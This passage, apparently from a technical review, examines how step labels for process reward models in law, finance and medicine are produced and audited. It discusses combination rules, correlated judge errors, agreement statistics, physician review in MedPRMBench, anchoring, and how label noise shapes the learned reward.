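The lowest score becomes the label, a number between 0 and 1, and the trained verifier later flags any step it scores below 0.5. *LegalReasoner* does not average the scores, because a high score on one measure could hide a failure on another. Taking the minimum also helps with a weakness of rollouts on two-way questions, where a completer that guesses between "support" and "reject" gives an empty step a potential of about 0.5, right at the threshold. A low progress score can still mark that step as bad.

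Under this scheme, "correct" comes close to meaning "agrees with the court that decided the case". This standard has advantages, since the court had authority to decide and heard the evidence, and its published reasons are free for the developer to use. But a court's reasoning is usually only one of several defensible lines of reasoning. In the dataset's illustration, a shirt manufacturer in financial trouble sold its rights to a quota of 330,000 shirts for \$5,500, although two experts valued them at \$50,000 to \$55,000. The court refused to set the sale aside, partly because prices fluctuated too much for hindsight to be a guide. Suppose a chain includes the step, "The price was about a tenth of the experts' valuation, so the sale was at a gross undervalue." A lawyer could reasonably argue that, and another judge might have agreed, but the step would probably score low because it conflicts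 with this court's reasoning.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) offers some evidence on this problem from outside law. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on sound items and its accuracy on faulty ones. On questions with one correct answer, showing the judge that answer raised its score from 0.65 to 0.92. When the judge looked for errors in summaries, showing it one acceptable summary did not help, and it scored 0.55 with the summary and 0.57 without it. A court's ruling resembles the single correct answer, while its reasoning resembles the acceptable summary, so comparison with the court is probably better for checking the final ruling than for checking the steps.

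The ruling may not be final. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) raises the question of whether a case's outcome means the first ruling or the result after all appeals. LegalReasoner's researchers left out Hong Kong's two appeal courts because their case descriptions are often incomplete. A trial judge's mistake can therefore remain the standard for scoring steps after a higher court has corrected it, and a step that anticipates the correction would score lower.

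Hindsight also affects the facts. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) points out that judges usually settle the facts only when they reach judgment, and *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) warns that the facts in a judgment may be selected and presented in light of the outcome. A model may then identify the outcome from the way the facts are written instead of predicting it. LegalReasoner's researchers increased this risk by having GPT-4 add facts from the court's reasoning and ruling, so that the description would support the court's decision. GPT-4 and human reviewers then looked for passages that revealed the outcome, but they seem to have missed one in the shirt case. The listed facts include a statement that price fluctuations ruled out hindsight as a guide, which nearly repeats one of the court's findings. That statement biases any rollout based on those facts towards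 the court's ruling, whatever the step says.

### How much the legal labels contributed

The headline result is a rise in agreement with the courts from 72.37% to 80.27%. Several parts of the system contributed to it.

| Version | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B trained on the rulings | 72.37% |
| LegalReasoner without checking or correction | 74.49% |
| Best of ten chains, chosen by a verifier trained on the legal data | 76.82% |
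| Full system with a prompted model as verifier (two versions) | 78.12% and 78.40% |
| Full system with the trained verifier | 80.27% |

Checking and correcting steps adds 5.8 points, but a prompted model gets about two-thirds of that gain without training on the step labels. The labels therefore seem to add about two points, a difference unlikely to be chance with roughly 23,000 test cases. The correction stage also looks up statutes and earlier cases, which the 72.37% baseline couldn't do. The scores and the labels both use agreement with courts as their standard, so a verifier that had learned the courts' habits would score well even if it reasoned badly about the law.

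*LegalReasoner* acknowledges that its automatic labels contain "inherent noise" and may not fully match expert judgement. The researchers labelled 160 training steps by hand, and the project's annotators were law undergraduates. GPT-4 matched the hand labels on 83.5% of steps, and the trained verifier matched them on 85.7%, a difference of three or four steps. The paper doesn't report how often the combined labels matched. It also doesn't report what share of the 160 steps were correct, so readers can't tell how well a labeller that accepted every step would have done.

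The paper's best evidence for combining signals comes from the same 160 steps. The verifier's accuracy fell to 78.3% without the rollout score, 80.6% without correctness and 83.2% without progress. The largest drop is only about twelve steps.

### Chinese finance questions and a weighted average

Fin-PRM uses exam questions from CFLUE, a Chinese financial benchmark with expert explanations of the answers. DeepSeek-R1 generated the reasoning chains. The researchers kept 3,000 chains, all on questions that the smaller Qwen3-8B could answer when it reasoned in writing but not when it answered directly. Each step in a chain gets three scores.

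| Score | Source |
|---|---|
| Importance | The share of eight continuations by a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-7B-Math, that reach the reference answer |
| Quality | A rating from 0 to 1 by a judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, for logic, correctness and progress |
| Accuracy | The average of two yes/no checks by the same judge: whether the step is a valid move towards the reference answer, and whether a list of financial terms and definitions supports every claim in it |

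The judge model also compiled the list of terms, using the expert's explanation of each question. A claim fails the factual check if the list doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. For example, if the explanation defines only the price-to-book ratio, a true remark about return on equity fails, and the step can score no more than 0.5 for accuracy.

A softmax function turns the three scores into weights, and the weighted average decides the label:

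$$r = \sum_{k} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}\, r_k, \qquad \text{label} = 1 \text{ if } r > 0.5$$

The weights depend only on the size of the scores, so the formula gives the most weight to whichever of the three signals has the highest score. *Fin-PRM* describes this as emphasising the most informative signal, but the highest-scoring signal may be the least informative. The combined score is never lower than a plain average.

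Fin-PRM also learns from a label for the whole chain. A chain scores 1 for a right answer, plus 1.5 times the share of relevant financial concepts it mentions, and counts as sound if the total exceeds 1.25. The researchers chose these numbers to penalise right answers that show little knowledge. But a chain with the wrong answer also passes if it mentions more than five-sixths of the concepts, since 1.5 × 5/6 is 1.25.

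The resulting PRM was useful in three tests. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 chains selected by the PRM raised its accuracy on CFLUE from 45.3% to 58.2%. Selection by two mathematics PRMs gave 56.5% and 57.1%, so the specialist labels added little in this test. In best-of-16 selection, the finance PRM beat majority voting by more than 5 points, while a mathematics PRM did worse than voting. Reinforcement learning with the finance PRM as the reward produced a model with 70.5% accuracy on CFLUE and 62.8% on FinQA, another finance benchmark. The paper reports a gain of 3.3 points over rewarding only the final answer.

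Experts wrote the explanations from which the models derived the labels, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports any human validation of the labels. The researchers also don't test the three step scores separately, so it's unclear which ones helped. The appendix includes one scored chain, about fee-earning bank business that stays off the balance sheet. All six steps score between 0.64 and 0.84 and so count as correct. One of them, at 0.686, reads as if DeepSeek-R1 had confirmed a definition against banking law and accounting standards. The model's prompt contained only instructions and the question, so it presumably relied on memory, and an expert might well reject the step as unsupported.

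### Medical steps checked against documents

*Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) gives one judge more evidence instead of combining separate scores. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, labels every step 1 or 0 using the question, the reference answer and passages from clinical guidelines, textbooks and other medical references. Labelling the training set cost about \$20. In one chain, a step attributes the eye symptoms of a patient with Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder, to an overactive sympathetic nervous system. The retrieved passage attributes them to autoimmune disease around the eyes, and the judge marks the step wrong. It accepts the chain's sound opening steps, which rollouts had scored low.

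The documents aren't independent of the answer, though. During labelling, the search query includes a chain that reached the right answer, so the search favours passages that support that answer. When the finished PRM scores new chains, the query includes a randomly chosen chain, which may be wrong. The published labelling prompt also describes the chains being judged as "wrong solutions". If the researchers used it for chains with right answers too, the wording may have encouraged false alarms.

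Yun and colleagues checked their labels against human labels on 180 steps, taken from five chains for each of three easier and three harder training questions. Two senior medical students labelled every step independently, and a physician with four years of experience reviewed all the labels and settled disagreements. The table gives the correlation between each kind of machine label and the human labels.

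| Labels | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with documents | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Fraction of successful rollouts | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 1 if any rollout succeeds | 0.70 | 0.31 |

If half the steps were correct and the judge erred equally often in both directions, a correlation of 0.74 would mean about 87% agreement. Yun and colleagues report neither the raw agreement nor the share of correct steps. Six questions are also far too few to represent medicine, and the judge's errors within a question are probably correlated. The harder questions were those that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly less than 10% of the time. A completer of similar strength would rarely reach the correct answer even from a sound step, so these questions were a difficult test for rollouts.

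The judge's labels also produced a better PRM, Med-PRM. When Med-PRM chose among 64 chains from Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy averaged 72.4% over seven medical benchmarks, compared with 70.0% for majority voting and 69.0% and 67.5% for the two PRMs trained on rollout labels. Med-PRM reads retrieved passages when it scores chains, so part of its lead comes from extra information rather than better labels. A version without retrieval still beat the PRMs trained on rollout labels, which is more direct evidence for the judge's labels.

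### One step under two rules

The choice of combination rule can reverse a label. Take an invented step in answer to the bank question: "Intermediary business stays off the balance sheet because the bank funds it with customers' deposits." It names the right kind of business but gives a false reason. Suppose seven of eight rollouts succeed (0.875), the judge likes the fluent explanation (0.8) and both accuracy checks fail (0). Fin-PRM's formula gives

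$$\frac{0.875\,e^{0.875} + 0.8\,e^{0.8} + 0 \cdot e^{0}}{e^{0.875} + e^{0.8} + e^{0}} \approx \frac{3.88}{5.62} \approx 0.69$$

so the step gets a 1. Under LegalReasoner's minimum rule it would get a 0. In Fin-PRM, two high scores always outweigh a failed accuracy check, and one perfect score can outweigh two zeros. If all eight rollouts succeed and the other two scores are 0, the formula gives 0.58, which is still a pass.

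Taking the minimum rejects a step whenever any signal does, so if the step had been true and the checking model had wrongly rejected it, the combined label would have been wrong too. The table shows the trade-off between rejecting sound steps and accepting flawed ones for 1,000 steps, of which 100 are flawed. It assumes that each signal either accepts or rejects a step, that each rejects 10% of sound steps and accepts 30% of flawed ones, and that their errors are independent.

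| A step gets a 1 if | Sound steps marked 0 | Flawed steps marked 1 | Share of the 0s that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, used alone, accepts it | 90 | 30 | 56% |
| All three signals accept it | 244 | 3 | 71% |
| At least two accept it | 25 | 22 | 24% |
| At least one accepts it | 1 | 66 | 3% |

The minimum works like the rule that all three must accept. Fin-PRM's formula falls between the last two rows. Neither rule is right for every purpose. A developer who plans to use the PRM for reinforcement learning has particular reason to worry about flawed steps marked 1. But if most of the 0s are wrong, the PRM learns to penalise sound reasoning, probably most often the unusual arguments that a specialist would value. LegalReasoner keeps the lowest score as a fraction, which reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it.

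### When signals agree for the wrong reason

Agreement between signals is weaker evidence that a label is accurate when the signals make the same mistakes. In the table, only 3 in 100 flawed steps pass all three signals, but that figure assumes the signals' errors are independent. If all three wrongly accept the same 20 of the 100 flawed steps, perhaps because they rely on the same faulty source, and each still accepts 30 in total, then about 20 flawed steps pass all three.

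Judge models do share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth from the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between the errors of its $n$ members:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Their ten judges, built from five open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 with each other and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies is therefore weak protection against shared errors. The errors of a strong judge and a small open one overlapped much less, with a correlation of 0.07, but the small judges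 were far less accurate.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar pattern when nine models judged how one sentence related to another. When the models were unanimous, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Using a different kind of judge may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models tended to be wrong on the same cases.

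None of these studies measured step labels, and a rollout score may share fewer errors with a judge than two judges share with each other. The papers on LegalReasoner, Fin-PRM and Med-PRM don't measure the overlap between their signals, though their designs allow for a lot of it.

| System | Shared model | Shared answer | Shared text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalReasoner | GPT-4 extracts the court's reasoning, expands the facts and gives two of the three scores | The court's ruling affects all three scores | The facts and the standard come from the same judgment |
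| Fin-PRM | Qwen models run the rollouts, compile the terms and judge the steps | The reference answer decides the rollout score and half of the accuracy score | The expert's explanation supplies the list of terms |
| Med-PRM | One Gemini model writes every label | The judge sees the reference answer, which also determines the chain used in the search | The same passages can affect the labels on every chain for a question |

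When labelling models share a family, the overlap matters most if a model from that family also wrote the chain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark wrong answers correct when they make the same mistake themselves, especially when the answers come from models in their own family. Fin-PRM avoids the same-family form of this problem because DeepSeek-R1 wrote its chains and Qwen models labelled them.

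A wrong answer key can distort several signals at once. In Fin-PRM, both the rollouts and the check for valid moves towards the answer would reward steps that lead to the wrong option, and the list of terms would come from an explanation that supports that option. Only the quality score, which doesn't use the key, might reflect the error. If a step scored 0.875 for importance, 1 for accuracy and 0.1 for quality, the formula would still give 0.79.

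Judges sometimes follow a wrong reference and sometimes ignore it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges given wrong reference answers to factual questions often disregarded them in favour of what they already believed. But *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that models shown a deliberately false solution deferred to it and sometimes gave correct student answers almost no marks. The difference may depend on how well the judge knows the subject. If so, deference is more likely on obscure points of law or finance, where developers most need an independent check.

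Evidence from outside the answer key can help. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that were wrong according to the references but that human annotators judged correct. Judges given only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges given retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. The documents Med-PRM retrieves could serve the same purpose if the search for them didn't start from a chain with the right answer. Fixed rules can also help where a field has them. *Beyond Outcome Verification* describes a system that checks reasoning about the risk of bias in medical studies with rules drawn from published guidelines. Such rules can be incomplete, but they don't have the same gaps in knowledge as a language model.

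A developer can test for shared errors by having experts label a few hundred steps and counting how often two signals are wrong on the same step. If each is wrong on 20% of steps and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on 4%. If both are wrong on 15% instead, a label that both support is only slightly more reliable than a label from one.

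## How well machine labels match expert judgement

An expert who labels the same steps independently can catch errors that rollouts and judge models share. Researchers have rarely compared machine labels with expert labels, and the figures they report are hard to interpret without knowing how they measured agreement.

### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement, the share of steps to which two labellers give the same label, is misleading when most steps are correct. Suppose two labellers each mark a random 90% of steps correct without reading them. Both mark a step correct 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and wrong 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of steps. VersaPRM's training data has a similar balance, with a little under 10% of its labels being 0.

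Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from how often each annotator uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 0 for the two random annotators and 1 for perfect agreement. If they agreed on 91% of steps instead of 82%, kappa would be 0.5, because 91% is halfway between the 82% expected by chance and 100%.

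Kappa doesn't show what kind of mistake a labeller makes. To see that, a developer needs error recall (the share of wrong steps that the labeller marks wrong) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound steps that it marks wrong). The table compares four invented labellers with an expert who found 100 wrong steps among 1,000.

| Labeller | Raw agreement | Kappa | Error recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
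| Accepts every step | 90% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Rejects 10% at random | 82% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate | 91.5% | 0.54 | 60% | 5% |
| Strict | 85.5% | 0.48 | 90% | 15% |

The strict labeller catches 90 of the 100 errors but also rejects 135 sound steps, so most of its 0s are wrong. Its raw agreement with experts is therefore lower than that of a labeller that accepts everything.

Kappa depends on how common errors are, so comparing it across datasets is risky. If only 20 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, the moderate labeller's kappa would fall from 0.54 to 0.27, even with the same error recall and false-alarm rate.

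### Planting errors in medical reasoning

LegalReasoner's researchers checked 160 steps by hand, and Med-PRM's researchers checked 180. For *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had physicians review more than 14,000 pairs of medical reasoning chains. Each pair consists of a sound chain and a copy in which language models planted errors.

The questions come from seven medical datasets, one of which supplies explanations written by experts. For the others, language models wrote the reasoning chains, and the researchers kept only those that reached the reference answer. Models then outlined each chain's evidence, prerequisites and safety checks, and used the outline to plant errors of one to three types from a list of 14. A program compared the original and altered chains and marked every altered step as wrong. These labels use more information than most machine labels, because the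 program has both versions, whereas a judge model has to find the mistake itself.

The reviewers were 86 physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals. One physician judged both the original reasoning and the proposed labels, and a second, almost always a different person, checked the result and corrected 17.1% of the records. The first physician found mistakes in the original reasoning, which was supposed to be sound, in 12.2% of records. The rate was 17.7% for expert-written chains and 5.3% for model-written ones. The model-written chains may be sounder, or their fluent style may make mistakes harder to notice.

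The finished test set has 113,910 step labels across 6,500 questions, each with one sound chain and one altered chain. Another 6,870 questions are for training. The altered chains average 9.6 steps, of which 3.3 are wrong.

Two physicians separately labeled the altered chains for 1,000 questions. They agreed on 84.7% of the 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69. This implies a chance agreement of about 50%, because altered chains contain so many wrong steps. If each physician had accepted 90% of the steps, the same 84.7% would give a kappa of only 0.15. Raw agreement is therefore a poor measure for audits of ordinary chains. All 1,000 chains also came from the expert-written source, while a PRM usually scores text written by a model.

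Two physicians who disagree on 15% of steps can't both be right about those steps, so some of a judge model's apparent errors will be mistakes by the physician it is compared with. Some of the disagreement probably also comes from unsettled medical questions.

### Judge models and PRMs on the same steps

Zheng and colleagues asked 20 language models to label every step in the altered chains. Their main measure, PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores, one for wrong steps and one for sound steps. The F1 score for wrong steps combines error recall with the share of steps labelled 0 that are actually wrong. The table shows some of these models alongside several PRMs.

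| Labeller | PRMScore | Wrong steps caught | Sound steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the MedPRMBench labels | 86.6 | 75.7% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 75.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 73.7 | 82.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a mathematics PRM | 62.7 | 31.7% | 94.5% |
| Med-PRM | 56.1 | 83.8% | 39.9% |
| Meditron3-8B, a medical model, prompted | 46.8 | 9.7% | 96.4% |
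| QwQ-32B, prompted | 39.0 | 85.7% | 15.9% |
| A PRM that accepts every step | 38.5 | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 had the best score of the 20 prompted models, though newer models would probably do better. It caught more wrong steps than the PRM trained on the benchmark's own data but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Some of those rejections may be defensible. An unaltered step keeps its label of 1 unless a physician changes it, even if it builds on a planted error, so flagging that step counts as a false alarm.

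Combining several answers from the same model hardly helps. Four of the strongest models each labelled the chains for 800 questions five times, and combining each model's five answers changed its score by at most 0.87 points. Their mistakes are therefore mostly consistent across attempts, so if one of these models wrote training labels, many of its errors would be systematic.

Med-PRM rejected 60% of the sound steps. The test apparently didn't supply the medical documents that Med-PRM normally uses, so the result may understate its usual accuracy.

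The PRM trained on MedPRMBench found the exact location of the first error in 89.0% of the altered chains and wrongly flagged an error in 2.0% of the sound ones. It had an advantage over the prompted models because it had been trained on errors inserted in the same way.

### Errors that the trained PRM misses

The trained PRM caught some types of error much more often than others, which the overall scores don't show. The table gives the share of wrong steps it caught for each type.

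| Planted error | Example | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | Ordering a scan with contrast dye without mentioning kidney function | 53.4% |
| False or outdated medical claim | Diagnosing by obsolete criteria | 67.2% |
| Missing safety check | High-dose anti-inflammatory drugs for a patient on the blood thinner warfarin | 68.8% |
| Contradiction | No fever in one step, a persistent high fever in another | 71.3% |
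| Confused timing | Treating a sudden illness as a chronic one | 73.6% |
| Wrong context | An adult dose for a child | 81.0% |
| Too few diagnoses considered | Only heart disease for sudden chest pain | 84.9% |
| Confident claim against the facts | "Completely normal" electrolytes despite high potassium | 86.3% |
| Invented information | A normal kidney test that the case never mentions | 86.4% |
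| Circular argument | High blood pressure explained by high blood pressure | 91.5% |
| Redundant step | An MRI scan for obvious appendicitis | 94.6% |
| Distraction | Following an irrelevant detail of the patient's job | 95.5% |
| Alternatives dismissed | Calling surgery the only option when radiotherapy is equally accepted | 96.8% |
| Wrong number | Milligrams for micrograms | 97.5% |

The PRM did best on errors with a visible sign, such as a changed number. Spotting a false medical claim takes medical knowledge. A chain can also omit a prerequisite or safety check without stating anything false, as when one recommended amoxicillin to a patient with a penicillin allergy.

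Training on more examples of a given error helps a model detect it. In runs with equal amounts of training data, including chains with missing safety checks raised recall for those errors by 20.2 points, and including chains with missing prerequisites raised recall for those by 7.4 points. Each change also increased false alarms on sound chains by more than a point. PRMScore rose by 0.6 points with the safety-check chains and didn't improve with the prerequisite chains, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed most of the benefit.

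The strongest prompted models had their lowest average score on chains with redundant steps. This may have more to do with the definition of an error than with medical skill. The task counted a step as wrong if it had mistaken facts, flawed logic or missing prerequisites, or if it contradicted the case, but didn't mention redundancy. Under VersaPRM's instructions, an accurate but redundant step would get a 1. The trained PRM learned from thousands of labels that follow MedPRMBench's convention, which probably explains part of its 11-point lead over GPT-5.4.

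### The effect of physician review

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the physicians' corrections mattered by training Qwen3-8B on the data with and without them. Both versions used the same 6,870 questions, number of chains and training settings. The researchers repeated each run with three random seeds.

| Average of three runs | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| PRMScore | 86.5 | 84.8 |
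| Wrong steps caught | 76.7% | 70.1% |
| Sound steps accepted in altered chains | 94.3% | 96.3% |
| Sound chains with a false alarm | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| First error located exactly | 88.3% | 88.5% |

Review raised error recall by 6.55 points and cut false alarms on sound chains by more than half. However, it slightly increased false alarms within altered chains and made no clear difference to locating the first error. The last result is disappointing for a developer who applies the first-error rule.

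The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label accuracy. When a physician found a mistake in a supposedly sound chain, a language model rewrote the faulty steps, so review changed the text as well as the labels. The test labels went through the same review, which favours a PRM trained on reviewed data. The unreviewed labels, however, came from known alterations. Judge models that have to find mistakes themselves are likely to make more errors, so experts would have more to correct.

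### Planted errors and discarded corrections

A planted error may be easier to recognise than one a model makes unprompted. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words of single steps, without the question or the rest of the chain. The classifier rated the wrong step as more suspicious than a sound step of matched length and position about 75% of the time. The wording of planted errors therefore contains cues that a PRM could learn without assessing the medical content.

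In another test, the researchers swapped each question for an unrelated one and left the chains alone. The trained PRM gave 96.7% of steps the same label as before. The figure was 96.6% even for steps whose planted error was ignoring the patient's circumstances. A chain often restates the facts of the case, so the PRM could still detect an adult dose for a child without the original question. But its labels barely changed when the reasoning was about the wrong patient, which suggests that it makes little use of the question.

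Results in mathematics are more encouraging. Without further training, the same PRM scored 55.3 on ProcessBench, whose solutions contain models' own mistakes, compared with 10.8 for Qwen3-8B before the medical training. A PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5. Learning from planted errors can therefore transfer to natural ones, although the PRM caught only about half of the wrong steps. Zeng and colleagues' planted errors did not significantly improve VersaPRM overall, so how a developer plants errors may matter a great deal. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that physicians would need to annotate models' natural errors to show whether the benchmark predicts performance on real medical mistakes.

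The filtering of corrections is a separate problem. Three language models voted on whether each physician's correction was justified, and the researchers adopted it only if at least two voted for it. They discarded 1,600 candidates that failed, nearly 11% of the completed annotations. The vote was meant to remove corrections that were mistaken or too fussy, and some of these may have been. But it also removes cases in which a physician knew something the models didn't, and these are the most informative cases for measuring how well models match experts.

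GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were among both the voters and the models tested. Their scores are probably somewhat too high, because the test omits many of the cases in which they disagreed with a physician. The 84.7% agreement figure doesn't have this problem, since the researchers calculated it from the physicians' first responses. The public data includes those responses and the models' votes, so other researchers could restore the discarded cases and measure how much the scores change.

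### Agreement in law

Most of the evidence in law concerns units larger than a step. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, judge models and three legal experts rated the same lists of sentencing factors in 200 Chinese criminal cases. Le had law students classify the errors in 480 explanations of Vietnamese statutes. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) used four judge models, without human experts, to grade answers about Australian criminal law. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared human and automatic preferences between pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions.

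| Work | Who is compared | What they judge | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalReasoner | GPT-4 and human labellers | A single step | 83.5% |
| *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* | Qwen3-32B and three experts | A list of sentencing factors | Correlation 0.59 |
| Same | The experts themselves | A list of sentencing factors | Correlation 0.64 |
| Le | Two law students | Error types in a whole answer | Kappa 0.72 |
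| Franzone and colleagues | Four judge models | Whether the sources support a whole answer | 84.3%, kappa 0.38 |
| Same | Four judge models | Whether a whole answer is correct | 94.2%, kappa 0.77 |
| Huang and colleagues | Two human annotators | The better of two whole answers | 79.2% |
| Same | Humans and automatic scoring | The better of two whole answers | 79.9% |

In the sentencing study, the lists contained factors such as the amount stolen, a confession or the victim's forgiveness, and the scores ran from 1 to 10. Qwen3-32B's correlation with the experts is close to the experts' correlation with each other, but this makes the model look better than it is, because the researchers compared it with the combined score of three experts, which is less noisy than one expert's score. If 0.64 is the average correlation between pairs of experts and their errors are independent, a fourth expert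 would correlate at about 0.73 with the average of the other three. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o did worse than Qwen3-32B, at 0.45 and 0.32. Correlation also doesn't measure leniency, so a judge that scored every list two points too high could still correlate perfectly with the experts.

The experts and the models had slightly different instructions. The experts had to lower the score if an important factor was missing. The models' prompt listed penalties for vague, contradictory or speculative factors but none for omissions. Some of the gap between models and experts may therefore come from the prompt.

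Franzone and colleagues' results show how raw agreement can mislead. Their judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether the sources supported an answer, but chance alone would give 74.7% agreement because 86% of the labels were "fully supported". The same judges agreed much better on correctness and completeness, for which they had a reference answer. Labelling a step is often more like checking support, since most datasets have no reference for individual steps. The judges' high agreement on correctness doesn't mean they were right, because they may share errors.

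Le's kappa of 0.72 measures agreement between people, so it is not direct evidence about machine labels. It does suggest that readers with some legal training can apply a list of nine error types fairly consistently, even before discussing their disagreements.

In Huang and colleagues' double-blind check of about 5% of the pairs, two annotators agreed on 96.2% of comparisons between drafted legal documents but only 64.7% of comparisons involving analysis of facts, evidence and disputed issues. Guessing would produce agreement about half the time. The samples are small, but the analysis tasks are closer to reasoning steps. The final benchmark keeps only pairs on which a human reviewer endorsed the automatic preference. Claude Opus 4.7 matched 86.9% of these preferences, and would probably have matched fewer if the benchmark had included the excluded pairs.

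### Narrower questions for health answers

A judge may agree more closely with experts when it answers specific questions instead of giving one overall score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google Research built RubricsTree, a set of more than 100 yes/no criteria for answers from a personal health assistant. A language model selects the criteria that apply to each question. Some criteria check whether the answer includes a clinically necessary point, so the judge can detect omissions.

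RubricsTree reached a kappa of 0.79 with six experts who hadn't helped to write the criteria, compared with 0.43 for an existing method based on general principles. Agreement was perfect on questions about health data, but kappa was only 0.66 on explanations. These results concern whole answers, and reasoning is probably more like explanation than like reading data. Even so, the results are consistent with the REVEAL experiments.

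### Anchoring in label audits

A reviewer who sees a machine's label before deciding tends to accept it, an effect known as anchoring. Even a careful reviewer can do this. Suppose that, in the haemophilia chain, a judge model puts the 0 on step 8, the claim that half of the children will have the disease. The reviewer checks the arithmetic, sees that the claim is false and approves the label. The first mistake is in step 5, but the label gave the reviewer no reason to look there.

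In MedPRMBench's agreement test, the two physicians worked separately but saw the same proposed labels. Accepting the proposed labels made them that physician's own, so two physicians who both accepted them would agree on every step. If each had independently approved half of the chains without reading them closely, they would agree automatically on a quarter of the chains. Agreement on the remaining chains would then need to be only about 80% to produce the reported 84.7%. At 80% agreement, kappa would be about 0.59 instead of 0.69.

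The physicians didn't approve every machine label. They disagreed with each other on 15% of steps, and because there were only two possible labels, one of them must have overridden the machine on each of those steps. The machine's labels can therefore have matched an average physician's on at most about 92% of steps, even though the machine had information about which steps it had altered and any anchoring would have raised agreement.

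If the VersaPRM auditors saw the judge's verdicts first, anchoring may have inflated the 83% and 70% agreement, as with Yang and colleagues' checkers.

The simplest way to keep the machine's labels from influencing an expert is to hide them until the expert has finished. This costs more, because an expert can usually approve a label faster than they can write one. A developer who can't afford it for every step could hide the labels on a random half of the chains and compare agreement rates between the two halves. The developer could also show reviewers some labels known to be wrong and count how many they correct. If they correct 60 out of 100, an audit in which they change very few labels is weak evidence that the labels are good.

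### Biology and economics

The expert comparisons above cover only medicine and law, and VersaPRM's audit was too small to give usable figures for biology or economics. In biology, a developer could test a judge model against the first-error annotations in *LSR-Ben*. In economics, *EconCausal* can help check causal claims, but not whether a reasoning step uses the right economic model.

The medical results suggest where machine labels in biology and economics might be weakest. Wrong outside knowledge was the most common type of biology error in *LSR-Ben*, and the PRM trained on MedPRMBench missed about a third of false medical claims. That PRM also missed nearly half of the missing prerequisites, an error that resembles predicting the effect of a minimum wage without asking how many employers compete for workers. These comparisons are rough, since the PRM learned from planted medical errors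 and a judge model may have different weaknesses. An audit in either field should still include enough errors of these kinds to measure recall for each separately.

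## How label errors pass into a trained reward model

The harm from wrong labels depends on what the PRM learns from them, so an audit that only counts errors can't measure it. The same number of errors can leave the PRM's ranking of steps intact or cause it to score bad steps above good ones.

### The score a PRM learns

Take a large group of steps that look alike to the PRM, of which a share $q$ are correct. The labeller marks a correct step 0 with probability $b$ (a false alarm) and a wrong step 1 with probability $a$ (a miss). The share of the group labelled 1 is then

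$$\tilde q = (1-b)\,q + a\,(1-q) = a + (1-a-b)\,q$$

The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the PRM's score equals this share, so a PRM with enough data learns $\tilde q$ instead of $q$. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives the same formula for yes/no labels in general and lets both error rates vary between examples.

If the rates are the same for every step, the formula is a straight line with slope $1-a-b$. The slope is positive as long as $a+b$ is below 1, so the PRM still ranks steps in the right order. With $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$, a step with $q=0.9$ scores 0.84 and one with $q=0.3$ scores 0.48. At $a+b=1$ every step gets the same score, and above 1 the order reverses. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) builds on the fact that uniform noise changes the best threshold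 for accepting an item but not the best ranking. In the example above, a developer who wanted to accept steps with $q$ above 0.5 would have to set the threshold at 0.6.

Uniform noise still has costs. The gap between the two steps has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.36, so the PRM needs roughly 2.8 times as many labels to tell them apart. Li and colleagues calculate a related effect for a simplified model of training in which the labeller flips every label with probability $\eta$. The average squared size of the correction from one step, leaving aside a factor for the step's features, changes from $q(1-q)$ to

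$$(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q) + \eta$$

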